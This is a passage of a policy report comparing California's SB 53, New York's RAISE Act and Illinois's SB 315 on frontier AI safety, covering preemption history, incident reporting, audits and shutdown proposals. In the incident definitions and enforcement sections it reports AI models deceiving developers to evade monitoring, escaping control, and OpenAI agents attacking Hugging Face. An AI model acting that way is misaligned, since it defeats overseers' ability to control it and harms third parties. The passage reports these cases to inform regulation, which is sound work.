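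According to the Center for Responsible Lending, an advocacy group, an earlier phase of the project found that national banks' share of the subprime market rose from 9 to 20 percent between 2004 and 2007 in the states where they had previously faced stricter laws. It also found that the foreclosure rate in June 2008 was 12 percent higher in states without laws against predatory lending. These descriptive figures show only association. *The Preemption Effect* acknowledges that a 2009 analysis, which found fewer foreclosures in states with stronger regulation, had not controlled for other possible causes.

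The later comparison is considerably better evidence, but it also has weaknesses. Lenders were not randomly assigned to regulators, so if banks that wanted to make risky loans sought national charters, part of the difference would reflect which banks became national rather than how the exemption changed their behavior. A program for state attorneys general at Columbia Law School paid for the 2010 report, and attorneys general had a stake in the answer, although the later article appeared in an academic journal. The OCC's rule also cannot explain the whole mortgage crisis, because many subprime loans came from companies that were neither national banks nor their subsidiaries.

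Congress narrowed preemption in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. National banks remain exempt from some state consumer finance laws, but generally only where a law discriminates against them or prevents or significantly interferes with the exercise of their powers. The OCC must decide preemption case by case and support its decisions with substantial evidence. The act also ended the exemption for subsidiaries, which reversed the result in *Watters*. It created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to write and enforce federal rules, and it let states give consumers more protection than federal consumer finance law does.

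State laws also influenced the federal standards. DeBold argues in a paper on predatory lending that the act's mortgage title mostly repeated protections that many states already had. Because the federal standards were a floor, the state mortgage laws remained enforceable after the bureau's new acting director ordered its staff to stop most of their work in February 2025.

### Which conditions mattered, and how far AI resembles these cases

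The first Trump administration opposed both SB 822, California's net neutrality law, and the state's greenhouse gas standards for cars. It could withdraw permission for the car standards because Congress had banned such state rules in 1967 and let the EPA grant exceptions. It had no comparable control over SB 822. Since the administration opposed both, the difference lay in whether California needed federal permission to regulate.

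The mortgage laws rested on the states' own authority, as SB 822 did, but they still failed against national banks. Congress had given the OCC power over those banks, and the agency used it to replace strict state duties with a weaker federal one. The FCC could not do this once it had renounced its authority over broadband. A federal agency that regulates an industry lightly may therefore threaten a state law more than one that has stopped regulating it.

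SB 822 is the closest precedent for the state frontier AI laws, which also need no federal permission and face no agency with general authority over the industry. *Mozilla* suggests that an agency will need more than a preference for light regulation to displace them, and the same problem faces the Federal Trade Commission's proposed statement on state AI laws. But the precedent covers only preemption by an agency, so it offers no protection if Congress passes a preemption statute. AI developers can also raise constitutional objections that the Ninth Circuit did not have to consider in *ACA Connects*.

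Drafting was also easier for the states in 2018, because they could copy a complete set of federal rules that providers had followed for three years. Biden's order on AI gave them only a reporting duty and a computing threshold to copy. A delay like California's would probably do more harm in AI, because a frontier developer can release several generations of models in 33 months, while broadband service changes slowly.

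Mortgage lending would become the better comparison if Congress put a federal agency in charge of frontier AI and let it exempt developers from state law. Developers would then have good reason to support a lenient regulator, as banks did. The OCC's argument about the cost of complying with many state laws would also apply to AI companies. Congress might later limit such an agency's power, as it limited the OCC's through Dodd-Frank, but Dodd-Frank took a financial crisis and came six years after the OCC's rule.

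## What does California's SB 53 require, and how has it worked so far?

California moved faster on AI than it had on net neutrality. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, a little over eleven months after Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement. The act requires the largest developers to publish their own safety rules, follow them, and report certain serious incidents to the state, but it sets no standard for how safe a model must be.

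### Which companies and risks the act covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which it defines as people or companies that have trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count toward the total, so a company can cross the threshold by training an existing model further.

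SB 53 places its heaviest duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. A laboratory with little revenue of its own therefore qualifies if a high-revenue company controls it. Investment doesn't count as revenue, so an independent start-up with little revenue would not qualify even if it had an equally capable model and billions in investment. In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledged that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, which might require further legislation.

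The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to a very large loss in a single incident. The loss must be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done at least one of the following:

- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
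- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Because the loss must come from a single incident, harm that builds up gradually falls outside the definition. A model that stole $2 million from each of 1,000 companies in unrelated thefts would do $2 billion of damage without meeting the definition. It also excludes risks from the federal government's lawful activities.

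### What developers must do

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company approaches ten subjects, including the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, and its protection of unreleased model weights. The legislature chose the subjects but let each company decide how to address them. A new president cannot repeal these commitments, but a company may weaken its own framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

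A frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers must report basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies may redact any of these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

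Transparency reports cover only models that a company makes available to others. For models it uses internally, a large developer must send confidential summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

Every frontier developer must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The act recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

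- someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

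This threshold is high. Under the first category, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if nobody was hurt. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates of stricter regulation want a lower threshold, so that developers would have to report more incidents like the 2026 cyberattacks by AI agents.

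SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A frontier developer may not punish or silence these employees if they report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. If an employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Other employees who discover a violation must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

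Large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, one maximum penalty would be about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. The penalty clause doesn't mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also publish transparency reports and report incidents. Employees can sue over retaliation, but only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalties. The duties' practical effect therefore depends heavily on that elected official's priorities.

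SB 53 requires companies to publish a safety framework and obey it, and to report incidents. It also protects whistleblowers. The federal reporting duty under Biden's order, which Trump revoked, included none of these. But the order did require advance notice of training and full test results, which SB 53 does not.

### How a federal standard can stand in for the state's

If the federal government starts regulating AI again, SB 53 could let developers follow a federal incident-reporting standard instead of California's. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if its reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter and it aims to assess, detect or reduce catastrophic risk. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal standard. As long as it does, California treats it as having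 met the state's incident-reporting duty, though its other duties under SB 53 continue.

Suppose Congress required developers to report serious incidents to a federal agency within 72 hours, and California designated that law as a substitute for its own reporting requirement. A company that opted in would report only to the federal agency. If it failed to report, it would violate both SB 53 and the federal law, and California's attorney general could sue a large developer even if federal officials ignored the breach. California could enforce designated federal guidance in the same way, even though such guidance is often not binding on its own. If Congress later repealed its law, the Office of Emergency Services would have to withdraw the designation, and California's reporting requirement would apply again.

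This is useful for a hedge because, unlike with net neutrality, the state would not need to pass a new law after a federal reversal.

The switch back to state reporting may not be smooth. The Office of Emergency Services has to act first, and the law doesn't specify what a company must do in the meantime if the federal standard it chose no longer exists. A federal standard can also be designated even if California receives no incident reports under it, so the state might resume collecting reports after years without any. The clause has little to apply to for now. No federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents as of September 2026, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

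SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. For example, if a defense agency's contract required secrecy about a model, the developer might not have to publish some of the information SB 53 otherwise requires. Federal agencies may therefore be able to use contracts to limit the act's requirements for individual developers.

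### Where "trust but verify" came from

California began working on frontier AI legislation before the federal reversal. Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, while Biden was still president, and then asked a group of experts to propose an alternative. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, UC Berkeley dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist who had opposed SB 1047, led the group, which was named the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. According to TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’*, the group sought comments from more than 60 experts and published its final report on 17 June 2025.

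*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes its principles as "rooted in an ethos of 'trust but verify'". Under this approach, the state lets companies design their own safety practices because they hold most of the technical expertise, but it requires them to disclose evidence and gives public bodies the power to check their claims.

When Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, California's working group of experts was already writing a policy, and Senator Scott Wiener was ready to use it. Newsom also presented SB 53 as a response to federal inaction. In his signing statement, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he argued for state policy "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework".

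SB 53 carried out the "trust" half of the design more fully than the "verify" half. The working group had concluded that the industry needed independent evaluations, but the act doesn't require large developers to hire outside evaluators. It requires them to describe their approach to outside assessment and disclose how far evaluators were involved. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The advocacy group also quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough".

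Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scores the act against ten principles for AI governance, such as safety and accountability, and rates its alignment with them as only partial or vague. A disclosure law will naturally score poorly on such a test, but the analysis raises a fair question about whether disclosure is enough when the risk is catastrophic.

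Critics also complained that late amendments had weakened the bill's liability and whistleblower provisions. The Assembly amended it on 5 September 2025, less than four weeks before Newsom signed it. Before those amendments, an analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called the bill "narrower" than SB 1047 and "light-touch". The committee's analysis of the amended bill (2025) called it "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

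The enacted text partly supports the complaint. Its special whistleblower protections leave out contractors and former employees, who may know as much about a model's dangers as current staff. The act also gives people injured by an AI model no new right to sue the developer, although it preserves any rights they have under other laws. In its defense, SB 53 became law, whereas SB 1047 was vetoed and so would have protected nobody when the federal duty ended.

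### The record since January 2026

The public has seen little of how SB 53 works in practice, partly because the act exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblower reports from California's public records law. The act also gives the Office of Emergency Services until January 2027 to publish its first anonymized summary of incidents, and the attorney general's first summary of whistleblower reports is due at the same time. Until then, outsiders have no official count of the incidents developers have reported.

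Frameworks are easier to observe, but the legislature's findings say that the major developers had already published them voluntarily before the act. The findings add that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. In December 2025, Anthropic added a framework written specifically to comply with SB 53. For companies that already had a framework, the main change on 1 January 2026 was that breaking a published commitment became a violation of state law.

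The first prominent accusation of a breach came in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had classified as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI's framework required such a model to have extra safeguards against behavior like deception and sabotage, and that the company had released it without them. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. The company told Fortune it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

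Because of SB 53, this dispute is about whether OpenAI broke the law as well as whether it kept a promise, with a possible penalty of $1 million. But OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence, so vague drafting may work in its favor. A court could decide what the framework required only if the attorney general brought a case.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on the AI hosting company Hugging Face. The suit's two claims rest on older state laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, and no court has yet ruled on them, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give investigators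 full details. OpenAI says that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that it has engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

OpenAI had asked for a stronger act in August. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout a model's development. It also wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behavior that could breach another organization's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI's support makes it harder to argue that frontier developers cannot operate under SB 53, though a company under scrutiny for a hack also has an obvious reason to endorse regulation.

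*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute, on 10 November 2026, is the fullest assessment of how the state is implementing the act. It presents SB 53 as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". If governments regulate AI too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, serious harm may come first. The act is meant to give later legislators better evidence by forcing companies to disclose what they know.

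How much evidence SB 53 produces depends on choices California is still making. According to Singer and colleagues, these include which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports. They conclude that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for recursive self-improvement, which they describe as AI fully automating AI research and possibly causing an "intelligence explosion". They call SB 53 a critical first step and hope the federal government will learn from it.

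The report discloses that several contributors have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in the act. Cuéllar, who had co-led the state's working group, joined Anthropic. Dean Ball, one of the report's advisers, joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen, one of its writers, joined the Office of Emergency Services.

### What California added in 2026

California started to build the missing system of verification in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. From 2029, AB 1405 will bar anyone who hasn't registered with the state from selling or conducting audits of AI systems' compliance with California law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Auditors may not review their own earlier work or take jobs where a financial interest could reasonably be expected to impair their judgment. They also may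 not assign anyone to a client's audit who was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at that client within the past 12 months.

SB 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of auditors called independent verification organizations, which need a state credential. Both laws regulate auditors, but neither by itself requires a developer to undergo an audit. Mondaq notes that an audit may still help a company limit its legal liability.

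On 18 September, Newsom ordered state agencies to implement both laws sooner, which brought some deadlines forward by about a year. He also asked for proposals to strengthen SB 53 within two months. The agencies consulted four experts: Alondra Nelson and Jason Goldman, who had both worked in the White House, and professors Gillian Hadfield and Rob Reich.

Newsom presented the resulting recommendations on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that the licensed auditors would need enough access to the models to test them properly and would give regulators unredacted findings.

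Companies now choose and pay the organizations that evaluate them, which makes it harder for evaluators to be independent. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the panel suggested having state officials assign the auditors instead. The panel also wanted to cut the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees.

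Two further proposals would give California direct control over AI development. One would let the state cap recursive self-improvement. The other would let officials order an emergency shutdown if they had compelling evidence that a model posed an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of escaping human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, lift the order once the danger passed, and investigate afterwards.

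These powers go well beyond anything the federal government required under Biden, so they would create new protection rather than preserve what Washington dropped. They would also give developers a much stronger reason to seek help from Congress or the courts, because shutting down its best model could cost a large company far more than the small expense of publishing a safety framework.

The recommendations have no legal force unless the legislature adopts them. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has won a seat in Congress and plans to introduce AI safety legislation there.

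## What do New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 add?

New York's legislature passed a frontier AI bill in June 2025, more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Illinois passed one in May 2026. Both states ended up copying most of California's text, so their laws mainly provide a second and third source for SB 53's duties, though they also add several that California lacks. Until both laws take effect on 1 January 2027, SB 53 is the only one of the three in force.

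### How New York's bill came to resemble California's law

The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that passed in June 2025 was stronger than SB 53 in several ways. It would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It would have covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models, whatever their revenue. Penalties could have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to JD Supra. Developers would have had to publish a safety and security protocol, and the attorney general could have read the parts they redacted, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

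Governor Hochul approved the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, about a week after Trump signed his order against state AI laws. According to Davis Polk, she did so on condition that the legislature pass agreed amendments to bring the act closer to California's law. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". The legislature then repealed and replaced the whole text, and Hochul signed the new version on 27 March 2026.

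The amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. They also delayed the start date by more than nine months, from 90 days after signing to 1 January 2027. They replaced the test based on computing costs with California's revenue test, so an independent laboratory with little revenue would avoid New York's heaviest duties too.

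Incident reporting also became narrower. The June 2025 bill would have required developers to report the theft of a model's weights if it showed an increased risk of critical harm. Mondaq lists "unauthorized use" of a model among the other reportable events. The amended act adopts California's definition, which covers a theft of weights only if it leads to death or bodily injury.

One argument for this narrower approach is that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative research organization, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for that reason. Companies also benefit from doing the work only once. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York and California require identical frameworks and transparency reports.

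California requires a company to describe in its framework how it "approaches" each subject, whereas New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. The difference may matter in disputes like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, in which OpenAI's defense was that its framework was ambiguous. New York's attorney general could argue that a framework too vague to apply is itself a violation, although no court has yet interpreted the New York wording.

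New York gave up some protection by amending the RAISE Act to match California's text, but the change has not won White House support. In September 2026 a White House official told Newsday that "a patchwork of conflicting state laws would undermine American innovation". The amended act may still be easier to defend before Congress and the courts.

### What New York adds to California's duties

The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate, 2026) gives frontier developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, while California's SB 53 gives them 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot wait for its internal investigation to end before reporting.

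The reports will go to the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. DIGIT can accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's, as California's Office of Emergency Services can. But a developer that chooses the federal standard must send DIGIT a copy of every report when it files the original with the federal government. California's SB 53 has no such requirement. If the federal government abandoned its standard, DIGIT would have the earlier reports, while California might not.

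Large frontier developers also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of DIGIT's costs. The statement gives the company's names, addresses, contacts and main owners. A privately held company must list everyone who holds at least 5 percent of it or did so in the past five years. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or earlier if ownership of the model or other reported information changes.

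This resembles a license, but the act gives DIGIT no express power to reject a company because its model is unsafe. The specific penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company covered. The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson would not explain how New York would act against companies that fail to register.

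The act also requires large developers to send DIGIT quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. California requires these summaries too, but lets a developer choose another reasonable schedule. In New York, DIGIT has to agree to a different schedule. Guidance from the Department of Financial Services requires developers to submit each summary within 30 days of the end of the quarter, according to the National Law Review.

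If a large developer doesn't report an incident, omits a required document, makes certain misleading statements or fails to follow its own framework, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. California's maximum stays at $1 million for repeat violations.

DIGIT may matter more to the hedge than any of these duties, because it can write regulations. It can require developers to publish or report more information, such as what they learned after an incident, without a new law. A later governor's appointees could withdraw those regulations but not the duties in the statute.

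The fees also give DIGIT some financial security. Legislators must still approve its spending, but closing it would save taxpayers little. Fees can make a regulator too attentive to the companies that pay them, a concern that arose with the OCC and national banks. The danger is smaller here because a developer cannot take its fees to a rival regulator, as a bank could by changing its charter.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees must rely on New York's general labor law. Nor does it require audits.

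### New York's preparations for January 2027

Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time employee on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the law was due to start. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) identifies him as Marc Gilman, a former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake, who will be deputy director. He can draw on Department of Financial Services staff who already work on AI and cybersecurity. WRFA reported that more full-time employees would join in the following weeks and months.

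DIGIT will start with frontier developers but will also work on other issues. Hochul wants it to become the state's central authority on digital safety, according to EIN Presswire's *In the Finger Lakes Region, Governor Hochul Highlights First Statewide Moratorium*. The office's small staff may later have to divide its time.

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January to register. On the same day, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University. According to SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026), more than 80 researchers from across the state will test advanced AI systems at the center. They will use the computers of Empire AI, a $500 million public-private research initiative. The interim directors are two computer scientists, Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette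 Wing of Columbia University.

The center will also help DIGIT review companies' safety frameworks, The Paypers reports. This could give New York some of the independent checking that SB 53 lacks. But the RAISE Act does not require developers to give outside researchers access to their models, so the center will probably need a company's consent to test a model before release. Its initial funding was a $30 million gift from private donors and a $25 million capital investment from the state university system, according to EIN Presswire's *Independent AI Research Center Coming to SUNY Binghamton*, but neither guarantees an annual budget.

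Outsiders will have to wait to judge how well this works, because DIGIT doesn't have to start publishing annual reports until January 2028. The reports must include anonymized information on incidents and any changes DIGIT recommends to the act. Hochul has already said the state could look into further safeguards, including a "kill switch" like the one proposed in California.

### What Illinois requires

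Illinois legislators passed SB 315 by 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). Party competition cannot fully explain the unanimous House vote. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026. Anthropic supported it and sent representatives to the signing, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026).

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three states' laws as sharing one core template. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as SB 315 is formally known, uses the same thresholds for frontier models and large developers and the same definition of a critical safety incident. It takes effect in two stages:

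- From 1 January 2027, frontier developers must publish transparency reports, report incidents within 72 hours and respect whistleblower protections. Large developers must also register every year, pay fees and submit summaries of internal risk assessments.
- From 1 January 2028, large developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework and hire an independent auditor every year.

Illinois requires developers to send incident reports to both its emergency management agency and its attorney general. In New York, the attorney general sees a report only if DIGIT passes it on. Illinois also added SB 315 to its general Whistleblower Act, which protects any employee who discloses a violation in good faith, including those who do not work on safety.

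The Illinois act lets federal rules replace much more of the state's law than California's or New York's does. If a developer follows a federal standard that Illinois has designated, the state treats the developer as complying with the whole act, not just with incident reporting. In return, the federal standard must meet a higher test, requiring both incident reports and independent audits that are at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

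SB 315 also stops cities from regulating frontier models. Its provisions are severable, so a court can strike down some and leave the others in force. If a court blocked the developers' duties but kept the ban on local rules, Chicago could not pass its own rules to replace those duties.

### How the Illinois audits will work

Latham & Watkins notes that no other state requires frontier developers to undergo an annual compliance audit. The developer chooses the auditor, who must have demonstrated competence and experience employing or contracting technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

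These rules leave the developer considerable influence. It can replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year, and Illinois has no register of approved auditors like the one California is setting up. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but frontier AI safety is too new a field to have settled standards like those in financial auditing.

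Illinois's SB 315 requires an audit of whether the developer has complied with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal risk summaries. This is narrower than the safety audit of frontier models that Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes. Suppose a company's framework promised one day of testing before each release to check whether the model could help someone make biological weapons. An auditor who confirmed that the test had lasted a day could report full compliance on that point, even if a useful test would take a month.

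Within those limits, the audit could be quite thorough. The auditor must have access to all the material reasonably needed, including unredacted versions of published documents. A company may restrict note-taking or insist that the auditor read sensitive files on its premises. The final report must cover:

- whether the company has substantially complied;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them and recommendations;
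- the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority;
- the auditor's methods, staff and conflicts of interest.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. Officials can ask for access, but the act still allows the company to redact material for trade secrets, security and similar reasons. The company must keep a full copy while the model is deployed and for five years afterward.

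Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit as a shift from disclosure by developers to independent verification. The audit will come late for a hedge against the current administration, because a company must hire its first auditor in 2028 and the act sets no deadline for finishing the audit. Some of the first reports may not appear until 2029, when Trump's term ends.

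### Which duties would survive the loss of one law?

All three laws impose most of the duties, so those duties would remain even if two of the laws were repealed or blocked in court. The table covers the case where a legislature repeals one law, or a court blocks it, and the other two remain in force.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | If one law falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | In force | From 2027 | From 2028 | Survives |
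| Publish a transparency report with a new model | In force | From 2027 | From 2027 | Survives |
| Report critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours, from 2027 | Within 72 hours, from 2027 | Survives, and at least one 72-hour deadline remains |
| Send officials summaries of internal risk assessments | In force | From 2027 | From 2027 | Survives, but only the remaining states receive them |
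| Register and disclose owners | None | From 2027 | From 2027 | Survives in at least one state |
| Follow special whistleblower rules | In force | None | From 2027 | Survives in at least one state |
| Undergo an annual independent audit | None | None | From 2028 | Ends if Illinois's law falls |

If California's SB 53 stopped applying in 2027, New York's RAISE Act would be the only state law still requiring a published framework, because Illinois's requirement does not begin until January 2028.

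A surviving duty may also cover less than the lost one. Anyone in the country can read a framework that a company publishes to satisfy New York. But the RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York. If a company built a model in San Francisco and used it only there, New York might be unable to require the internal risk summaries that California could no longer demand. The company would find it harder to avoid the Act if its New York staff used the model.

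The value of having several laws depends on whether they fail separately. Repealing California's law would not affect New York's or Illinois's, and an injunction against California's attorney general would not stop New York's from suing. But an act of Congress or a Supreme Court ruling could remove all three laws at once.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 percent chance that Congress or the Supreme Court blocks every state's law, and that otherwise each law has a separate 30 percent chance of falling. A duty found in only one law then has a 44 percent chance of disappearing (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3). The risk drops to about 27 percent if two states impose the duty and about 22 percent if three do. A fourth state would lower it by only 1.5 percentage points more, and no number of states could bring it below 20 percent. The real benefit of additional states is probably smaller, because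 the laws share so much wording that a successful lawsuit against one would give companies an argument against the others.

On these numbers, a second state adopting Illinois's audit requirement would reduce the risk of losing that requirement by about 17 percentage points, more than ten times the benefit of a fourth law requiring safety frameworks. California's November 2026 proposal for independent testing would come close to being a second audit requirement if the legislature adopts it.

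## Why does California law affect AI developers nationwide?

SB 53 can affect AI developers outside California in three ways. California has legal power over companies based or doing business there. A company may also find it cheaper to follow California's rule everywhere than to treat one state differently, and other states can copy the law. Copying is the most secure hedge of the three because, if a court blocked SB 53, a company could drop any nationwide practice it had adopted only because of that law, but it would still have to obey another state's version.

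### California's legal power over developers

California's economy produced $4.25 trillion in 2025, or 13.8 percent of the US total, according to the California Governor's Office in *California's economy leads again* (2026), which uses federal data. The Public Policy Institute of California's fact sheet *California's Economy* puts Texas second at 9 percent and New York third at 8 percent.

Much of the AI industry is in California. The California Governor's Office's *Trump's AI executive order advances corruption, not innovation* (2025) counts 33 of the world's top 50 privately held AI companies in the state. Fan's policy brief for business leaders, *Artificial Intelligence and California's Future* (2026), gives the same count and reports that California attracted 51 percent of US funding for AI start-ups in the year to mid-2025. The count excludes publicly traded companies such as Google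 and Meta, and many AI start-ups never train a frontier model.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a safety policy for frontier models by December 2025. Six are based in California: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and the coding start-up Magic. A seventh, xAI, operated from Palo Alto in its early years but now belongs to SpaceX, which is based in Texas. Microsoft and Amazon are in Washington state, Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The list doesn't include Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

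The text of SB 53 covers companies in all these places because the California Legislature did not limit its definition of a frontier developer to companies in the state. To enforce the law, however, the attorney general needs a court with jurisdiction over the company. California's courts can hear any kind of claim against a company that has its headquarters or charter in the state. They can hear a claim against any other company if the claim arises from or relates to that company's business in California.

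The Supreme Court interpreted this second rule broadly in *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021). Ford had first sold the cars elsewhere, but it had to face lawsuits in the two states where they crashed because it marketed and serviced the same models there. Microsoft and Amazon, which have offices and many customers in California, would struggle to avoid the state's courts. DeepSeek might ignore a judgment if it had no property in the United States. The Constitution also limits how far a state may regulate conduct outside its borders.

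Outsiders can't easily tell how many companies SB 53 covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 operations: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. CSIS infers that the act would apply to only those two developers. The actual number is probably higher, because companies often keep their computing figures secret. Anthropic has published a framework to comply with SB 53, and would have had little reason to do so if it thought the act didn't apply to it.

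### When one state's rule becomes a company's general practice

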